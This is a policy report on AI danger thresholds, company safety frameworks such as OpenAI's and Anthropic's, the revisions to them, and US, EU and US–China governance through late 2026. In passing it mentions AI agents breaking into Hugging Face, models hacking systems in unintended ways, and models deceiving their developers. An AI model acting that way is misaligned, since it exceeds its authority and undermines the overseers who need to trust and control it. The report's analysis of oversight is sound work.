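Companies had published their first danger thresholds without explaining how they chose them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed criteria for choosing these thresholds, or tripwires. Each should correspond to a plausible threat that might arrive fairly soon and would be hard to guard against. Without protections, there should be a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The tripwire should also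 be described clearly enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes that test, the developer has no practical way left to rule out the danger and should act as though it may be real.

| Tripwire capability | Misuse? | Example of a limit eval |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Yes, by individuals or small groups | The model guides an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty |
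| Helping a moderately resourced state program deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons | Yes, by states | People with some expertise use the model on safe tasks that normally need top experts |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Mainly, for example in elections | A persuasion expert tries to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services | Yes, by states | Security experts use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
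| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Yes, though defenders could use it too | Researchers who look for flaws measure how much faster they work with the model |
| Automating AI research or greatly speeding it up | Partly, since it also raises the risk of accidents | The model does the work of an AI company's researchers |

Automated AI research is on the list partly because it could bring all the other dangers sooner, as it does in *AI 2027*. It could also turn a lead of a few months into a vast advantage, which the leading company or country might abuse. Fraud isn't on the list, because banks could respond to early cases before the losses became enormous.

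Karnofsky was less sure that the two hacking tripwires justified expensive protections. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, far less than a pandemic could. He also thought the best response to a very persuasive model might sometimes be to let everyone use it, since a ban could leave only rule-breakers with its power.

He called the list a sketch. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time to work mainly on its safety policy.

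### OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's original 2023 framework rated the risk that remained after safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI could release a model only if this risk was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if it was High or below. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these rules with ones based on the model's capability. A model with High capability needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needed them during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

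Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still released the agent with the safeguards for that level, including refusal training and constant monitoring for dangerous biology. In February 2026 it took the same approach to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, which it released with extra monitoring and a scheme for vetted defenders. In both cases OpenAI had changed the rules well beforehand and could meet the new ones without a long delay to the model's release.

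GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the framework's requirements for a Critical model begin before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first Critical model. It began the release two days later, reserving the full hacking abilities for selected testers.

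This is the clearest case of a developer holding back work as a model approached a threshold. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and that might have led the company to tighten its controls even without a framework. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to Medium. The public version might have met that standard, but the version with full hacking abilities seems unlikely to have done so.

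### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic called its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 because it could no longer adequately show that the risk was low. The policy required stronger barriers against misuse and theft. Anthropic added classifiers to filter requests and answers, and it limited how fast data could leave its systems so that a large model would take longer to steal.

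On 14 May, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders or from employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through people bypassing the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic wasn't about to need the exception.

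Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can substitute for expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could design and use a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

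Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and treated it as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Under version 3.4, this means keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. If the company had decided that Opus 5.5 could help with novel weapons, its plan would have required it to extend these protections to more uses of the model, study the most worrying routes to an attack and share recommendations with policymakers, but not to delay the model.

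Before this decision, Anthropic had changed both its threshold for novel weapons and its response to models that reached it. In March 2025, it introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs. It revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", without indicating whether the new version would be easier or harder to reach. The response changed more. Under the earlier policy, people generally expected that a model at this level would need protection from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic could achieve this within two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

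### The pledge to pause

Anthropic removed that expectation on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Its changelog had described the 2024 version as keeping "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic recommends much stronger protections for the industry than it promises for itself. It also publishes safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models.

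Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. In biology, it could not show whether the risk was low or high. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels alone, since RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

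GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* singles out two justifications for the new policy. One is that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and the other is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, describes this incentive in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities or that protections were on track.

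Any if-then commitment has a serious problem when the evidence is ambiguous. If a company will lose billions by saying that the condition has been met, it will be tempted to say that it hasn't. A milder consequence should make the company more honest, but its answer will also matter less.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He treated the change as a matter of trust. In the LessWrong copy of the article, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is quoted as saying he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader then asked for evidence that he had called it empty in advance.

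Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy if other developers didn't follow similar rules, and that he had never meant such policies to make one company pause alone. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether his 2024 primer had given the same impression. Both sides could find support in the primer. In its example, a developer without adequate protections must stop, with no exception for competition, but a later passage suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model.

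The critics have the stronger argument about what outsiders could reasonably have believed, given the wording of Anthropic's own changelog. Whether keeping the pledge would have made anyone safer is a separate question.

### Objections to the approach

SaferAI's harm formula implies that a model's capability is a poor measure of risk, because harm also depends on who attacks and how often. A model would be less dangerous if every supplier of synthetic DNA checked its customers, but a tripwire based only on capability would trigger the same protections whether or not they did.

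Karnofsky accepts that "no AI risk is only about AI", but a developer can test its own model far more easily than it can count would-be terrorists. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) also warns that mature risk management could take decades. He compares early commitments to the first release of a software product, which a company improves as it learns from use. He would rather critics asked how often companies revise their policies than complained that the first versions lack rigour. A developer could also combine the two approaches by using a risk estimate to choose the capability line and updating the estimate when defences change.

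Because companies revise their policies often, they also face the objection that they change thresholds as their models approach them. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, so that reaching it would lead to more tests instead of automatically triggering stronger protections. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as the addition of a threshold for state weapons programs in 2025, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it had learned something or because the old one had become inconvenient.

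One response is retroactive commitments, in which developers ask what they would have promised in 2020 if someone had described today's models to them, and then keep that promise. In the strong form, they would pause until safety researchers agreed on which protections were needed and companies had put them in place. This would prevent people from getting used to abilities that would once have alarmed them. But nobody wrote these promises down, so each side can imagine the ones it likes. Some of the promises would also have been mistakes. In 2020, a sensible person might have promised to stop when a model outscored virologists on a difficult test, though such a score is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model's help. In a more modest version, developers would report whether each new model crosses the threshold in force a year earlier, as well as the current one.

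A third problem is that one developer's restraint may achieve little if its rivals continue. If attackers can use whichever model is least protected, every developer has to keep its promise. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of keeping theirs, the chance that all five do is about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Small companies may find their promises especially hard to keep. Painter mentions leading AI companies with fewer than 30 employees, where strong security might occupy the entire staff.

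This argument is stronger against pausing unilaterally than against adding protections unilaterally. A company with the most capable model can keep some attackers from using it until other companies catch up, and may make protections cheaper for everyone else. After Anthropic adopted its biology classifiers, some other companies introduced similar ones. The argument is also weaker if governments apply the rules to everyone, as Karnofsky wanted in the long run.

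Finally, tests can miss abilities. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

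Safety margins and limit evals reduce this problem, but they become more expensive as models improve. Painter described research tasks that METR had designed to take human experts about eight hours. AI models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He expected that developers would find it harder to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable and would have to rely more on evidence that their controls work, as has since happened in biology.

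### Whether the commitments bind

By early 2025, up to 20 companies had promised to publish policies of this kind. The record since then suggests that commitments can get a company to build protections it can afford. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons without something like its policy. Researchers had to build the classifiers, engineers had to run them cheaply, and other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions. A public goal backed by senior management helped get these busy people to cooperate. When someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

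This is one insider's account, and Anthropic might have built similar protections anyway to avoid a scandal. Karnofsky isn't sure the classifiers deserved so much effort. He is more doubtful about security, where he thinks the focus on preventing model theft may have drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements.

Public commitments also seem to slow a company's retreat from them. Anthropic took a year to rewrite its pledge and lost some trust by doing so, whereas a company can drop an unpublished plan in an afternoon. But Anthropic did retreat, before it had to choose between the pledge and its next model.

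Version 3.4 still includes some promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, and another if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. Both apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help make a novel biological weapon but could not yet automate AI research would trigger neither. The leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic may rarely have a clear lead. The company remains free to pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so.

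Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve each risk report. At least 200 employees can read the full version, which makes it harder to hide a bad decision. But Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information.

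In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky wrote that voluntary promises would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the law should hold AI developers to stricter standards than they would set for themselves.

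## How analysis reaches government decisions

Karnofsky feared that regulation would come too soon, eight years before he called for strict laws on AI developers. He thought early regulation would probably slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that the field he wanted to fund could frighten legislators into passing bad rules, because people paid to study misuse have a reason to seek attention for it, and alarming claims attract the most attention.

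In its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy guessed that work in the field would make unwarranted regulation less likely, because legislators who had thought carefully about their options would be slower to pass unnecessary rules. Governments might regulate AI anyway, and analysis could then improve the rules. Technical research seemed especially safe, since the public would see less need for regulation if computer scientists appeared to be dealing with the risks. By 2016, Karnofsky thought exaggerated press coverage had already made premature regulation a real danger, so careful people could not prevent it by keeping quiet.

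### What happened to premature regulation

The US Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and much of the fight in Washington has been over whether to stop states from passing their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

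State legislatures have been much busier. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. Colorado comes closest to a case of premature regulation. It passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC thinks the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Even if the first law was a mistake, talk of terrorists using AI is unlikely to have caused it, because the law dealt with matters such as discrimination in hiring and lending.

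The best support for the 2015 reply comes from California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, put similar measures into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto. Analysis helped to replace a stricter bill with a less strict one, much as Open Philanthropy had predicted. A supporter of SB 1047 could equally say that the analysis delayed regulation by a year and left the state with a weaker law.

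The prediction about technical research has held up badly. When Anthropic showed what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer networks, an administration that had opposed AI regulation began to consider requiring government clearance before some models were released. Its chief economic adviser compared the idea to drug approval, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The computer scientists had clearly taken the risk seriously, and this made officials more interested in regulating it. That counts against the research only if the rules weren't needed.

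### Routes into government

An alarming event can make a government want to act within weeks, which is too little time to write a good law from scratch, so a draft that already exists has a large advantage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June 2026. Seven weeks later, in the month of the Hugging Face break-in, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that in Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in the year and plans to reintroduce it.

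Elections create openings too. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. By then, a business leaders' group had a plan ready that called for mandatory incident reporting, government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. But the best idea may still lose. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

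Governments need expert staff who can recognise a useful paper and know which office could act on it. The influence of these staff can end with an election. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue talks with China on AI risks, but the team showed little interest. Permanent institutions are more durable. The American AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, continued under President Trump as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

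Testing institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AISI turn research into results about particular models, which ministers can use. They can also run tests that outsiders can't. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how CAISI and the national laboratories use classified data to assess whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons. But developers agree to CAISI's tests voluntarily, so a company could stop cooperating just when its results became worrying. The June draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

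A government can also adopt practices that companies already follow. CSET recommends this approach because comprehensive legislation may be years away and the companies have already worked out many of the details. Legislators can also have some confidence that an existing practice is feasible. But companies decide which practices are available to copy, and they are unlikely to volunteer for the most expensive ones.

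### From a promise to a legal duty

If-then commitments have gone furthest by this last route. Companies published frameworks based on them, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised governments that they would manage severe risks and be open about how they did it. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers write similar frameworks. California's SB 53 followed in September, then New York's RAISE Act and the draft in Congress.

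| Rules | What triggers the duties | Misuse named | Reports and audits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days; outside evaluators in most cases | Voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |
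| California's SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations; some duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI without meaningful human oversight | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; no audit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | Incidents within 72 hours; no audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
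| Federal draft of June 2026 | A developer of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks | Disclosure of risks before each release; audits every six months | Not law |

The federal draft appears to borrow some of its thresholds from California. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the federal draft uses the same two figures and the same $500 million revenue threshold. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have chosen all three numbers independently.

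Uplift research also seems to have influenced legislation. SB 53 excludes harm from information that a person could find in substantially similar form without an AI model, which is the same baseline used in the uplift experiments.

But when the commitment became law, the trigger for its duties changed from a dangerous ability to computing power and revenue. Regulators can easily check those figures, but a small company with a dangerous model escapes some of the requirements, and a specialised biological model trained with little computing power may escape them too.

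Under SB 53, large developers choose their own danger thresholds and must follow the framework they publish. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The European code stays closer to the original idea, because a developer that signs it agrees not to proceed with a model that fails its criteria for acceptable risk, although the developer still writes those criteria.

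California's law also has gaps in how it covers misuse. Its clause on cyberattacks covers AI acting without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal gang directs closely may fall outside it, however much the AI helps. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it leaves out an official who abuses AI under a law he helped to write, one of the cases that worried Dewey and the Forethought researchers.

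Congress could still override the state laws. The administration's legislative framework of March 2026 proposed that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The proposal on penalties matters most for misuse, because the person who commits the crime is usually a third party. Neither the framework, which is a recommendation, nor the December order is a statute that could displace SB 53.

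The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. In November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build better AI, a capability that is the last tripwire on Karnofsky's 2024 list.

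### Acting on incomplete evidence

A government that acts before the evidence is clear may adopt precautions that turn out to be useless, but one that waits may be too late to prevent the harm. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma. The dilemma is worse for AI than for most technologies because the evidence goes out of date so quickly, as it did during the laboratory trial with novices.

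Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments should base AI rules on scientific evidence and use policy to produce more of it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Some of them had helped write the advice Newsom commissioned, and SB 53 reflects much the same approach.

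In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They compare the AI debate to the ones over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies called for more evidence partly to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the evidence, so demanding proof can reward a developer for withholding a worrying test result and then pointing out that nobody has proved the danger.

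They therefore propose 15 goals for laws that bring evidence to light, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues want several of the same things. The two groups still disagree mostly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model. Both raise valid concerns about incentives, since companies may profit from doubt about the risks and large companies may also profit from alarm if the resulting rules are too expensive for their smaller rivals.

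Whether a rule is worth adopting can depend heavily on how easily the government can repeal it. In a hypothetical case, there is a 10% chance of a new kind of attack within two years, and a rule would prevent $500 million of damage if the attack came, so the expected benefit is $50 million. If the rule costs $20 million a year, it is worth adopting if the government can drop it after two years should the threat prove unfounded, because it would then cost at most $40 million. If the rule would stay in force for ten years regardless, it would cost $200 million, which is more than the expected benefit.

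Incident reporting, hiring experts and testing models cost little to start and are fairly easy to stop. CSET adds threat intelligence sharing between agencies and companies, much of which needs no new law. Building secure data centres or licensing every model would be harder to reverse, because companies invest in the new system and officials come to depend on it. An expiry date can make a measure easier to reverse. For example, the June draft's audit and transparency requirements would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

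The same draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for those three years. Fiefia called such a period "a lifetime in AI". At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in that time. Even a freeze that can later be reversed can therefore prevent a state from responding in time.

Waiting to regulate can also be irreversible. A government can repeal a rule that delays the release of an open-weight model by six months, but nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. This is a reason for a short delay with few drawbacks, to allow testing when a model shows signs of a severe and novel ability, but not for an indefinite ban, whose drawbacks would remain even if the tests found nothing.

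### Who would be told in an emergency

In California, AI developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That term mainly covers cases where a catastrophe has happened, someone has been hurt, or a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a developer discovers that its model can help novices make a dangerous virus, but nobody has yet used that ability, the finding may appear only in the company's regular risk summaries or in the report it publishes with the model. The developer might not have to report a failed attempt to make a virus with the model at all.

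The office receives the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to take the model offline. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can do little about copies of an open-weight model already in circulation.

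Slow reporting is another problem. California ordinarily gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but a model typically needed only about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest practice network. The deadline shortens to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a developer may not know in the first hours of a break-in whether the target is a shop or a hospital.

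No general law requires developers to report such cases to the federal government. CSET found that private companies hold vital information about the most advanced models and may keep quiet about incidents to protect their reputations. It considered the Department of Homeland Security the natural leader in an AI emergency, because an attack could spread from power to water to hospitals and the department already coordinates the agencies responsible for each. But the department and those agencies would need more people who understand AI. CSET also proposed a secure line for employees to warn the government when a company broke its own safety promises.

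Ministers in the European exercise with the fictional FlowGPT had a similar weakness, in that they couldn't check what the developer told them. Mandatory reports would not fully solve this. An agency that receives a technical warning at midnight also needs someone on duty who can tell whether it is serious, and it needs the authority to call the power companies without waiting for a meeting.

In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will also serve as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Its members plan to call their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened, then advise their colleagues. This could reduce confusion in Congress, but a caucus can't order a company to hand over its records or disconnect a model.

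Secrecy is hard to get right in these plans. CSET accepts that a government may want to conceal a new ability for a while so it can prepare, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad and leave the public unable to protect itself. In August 2026 the White House met the leading AI companies to settle how it would handle their most advanced models, and kept the resulting rules private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. They have good reason to be, because a company can't prepare for an emergency procedure it isn't allowed to read.

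### The White House accord

The private rules followed a June order in which Trump set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes that order as apparently a reaction to the models' hacking abilities. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred term for AI.

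Each company promised four layers of oversight:

1. controls that monitor its models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

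On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day.

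The accord is weaker than an if-then commitment because it specifies no dangerous ability and no point at which a company has to hold back a model. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single method of testing, so two auditors could approve very different levels of protection. No law enforces the promises, but Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows for the measures to become law later. The accord might therefore be another step along the route that if-then commitments took.

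Trump's accord has a precedent in the voluntary promises by AI companies that President Biden announced in 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also promised an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order that October, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The legislation never passed. Promises made to one president are evidently a poor substitute for a statute, and Trump's accord has the same weakness.

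Events explain the timing of the accord better than any paper does. In March the administration wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In September, after Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, it was asking for outside auditors. The promise to stop models from hacking in unintended ways closely matches the July accident. The December meeting also stressed unexpected access to computer systems, and there is less sign of new attention to deliberate misuse.

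Earlier analysis may explain the accord's contents. Researchers had recommended external audits and better internal oversight for years, and several signatories already had versions of both. But banks and other large companies manage financial risk in much the same way, with internal controls, auditors and a board committee. A corporate lawyer could have proposed the four layers without reading any AI research. Only drafts of the accord, or testimony from the people who wrote it, could show which explanation is right.

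### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China first held high-level talks on AI dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023, and discussed an emergency line like those that already existed for military crises. When their delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) bases this account on four people who attended. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

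Talks on the emergency line resumed only in the spring of 2026, when Mythos alarmed both governments. At their summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Analysts and diplomats had kept the three-year-old idea available but hadn't been able to make either government want it.

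In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, because neither government can pass on a warning it hasn't received. They would then need to agree on which incidents to report and find technical staff to handle them. They would also have to decide who answers at each end and whether a stolen model or a market crash counts as an incident, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out.

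A direct line between Washington and Beijing would be most useful when nobody knows whether an attack is deliberate. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington could say it was an accident and share what it knew before Beijing retaliated. RAND's robot insurgency exercises suggest that officials could easily guess wrong without such a call. The line would help less against misuse by either state, because a government that had ordered an attack could use it to deny responsibility. Its usefulness for warning about a criminal group with a stolen model would fall between these two cases, since both governments would want to stop the group but might not want to admit the theft.

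Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. The details of the channel were still unsettled that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

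The nuclear agreement of 2024 shows that governments can act on a danger before it causes a disaster, but it was narrow and required little of either side. The broader channel seems to have required an event, but that event was partly a result of research. Mythos had not attacked anyone when its abilities alarmed Washington and Beijing. Officials knew about those abilities because its developer and AISI had tested it. Without the tests, they might have learned about them only from a real attack.

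Researchers may soon be better able to compare how analysis and events influence government decisions. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. If the White House publishes the report, researchers could check which recommendations had appeared in earlier studies, which had come from the companies, and which responded only to the summer's incidents.
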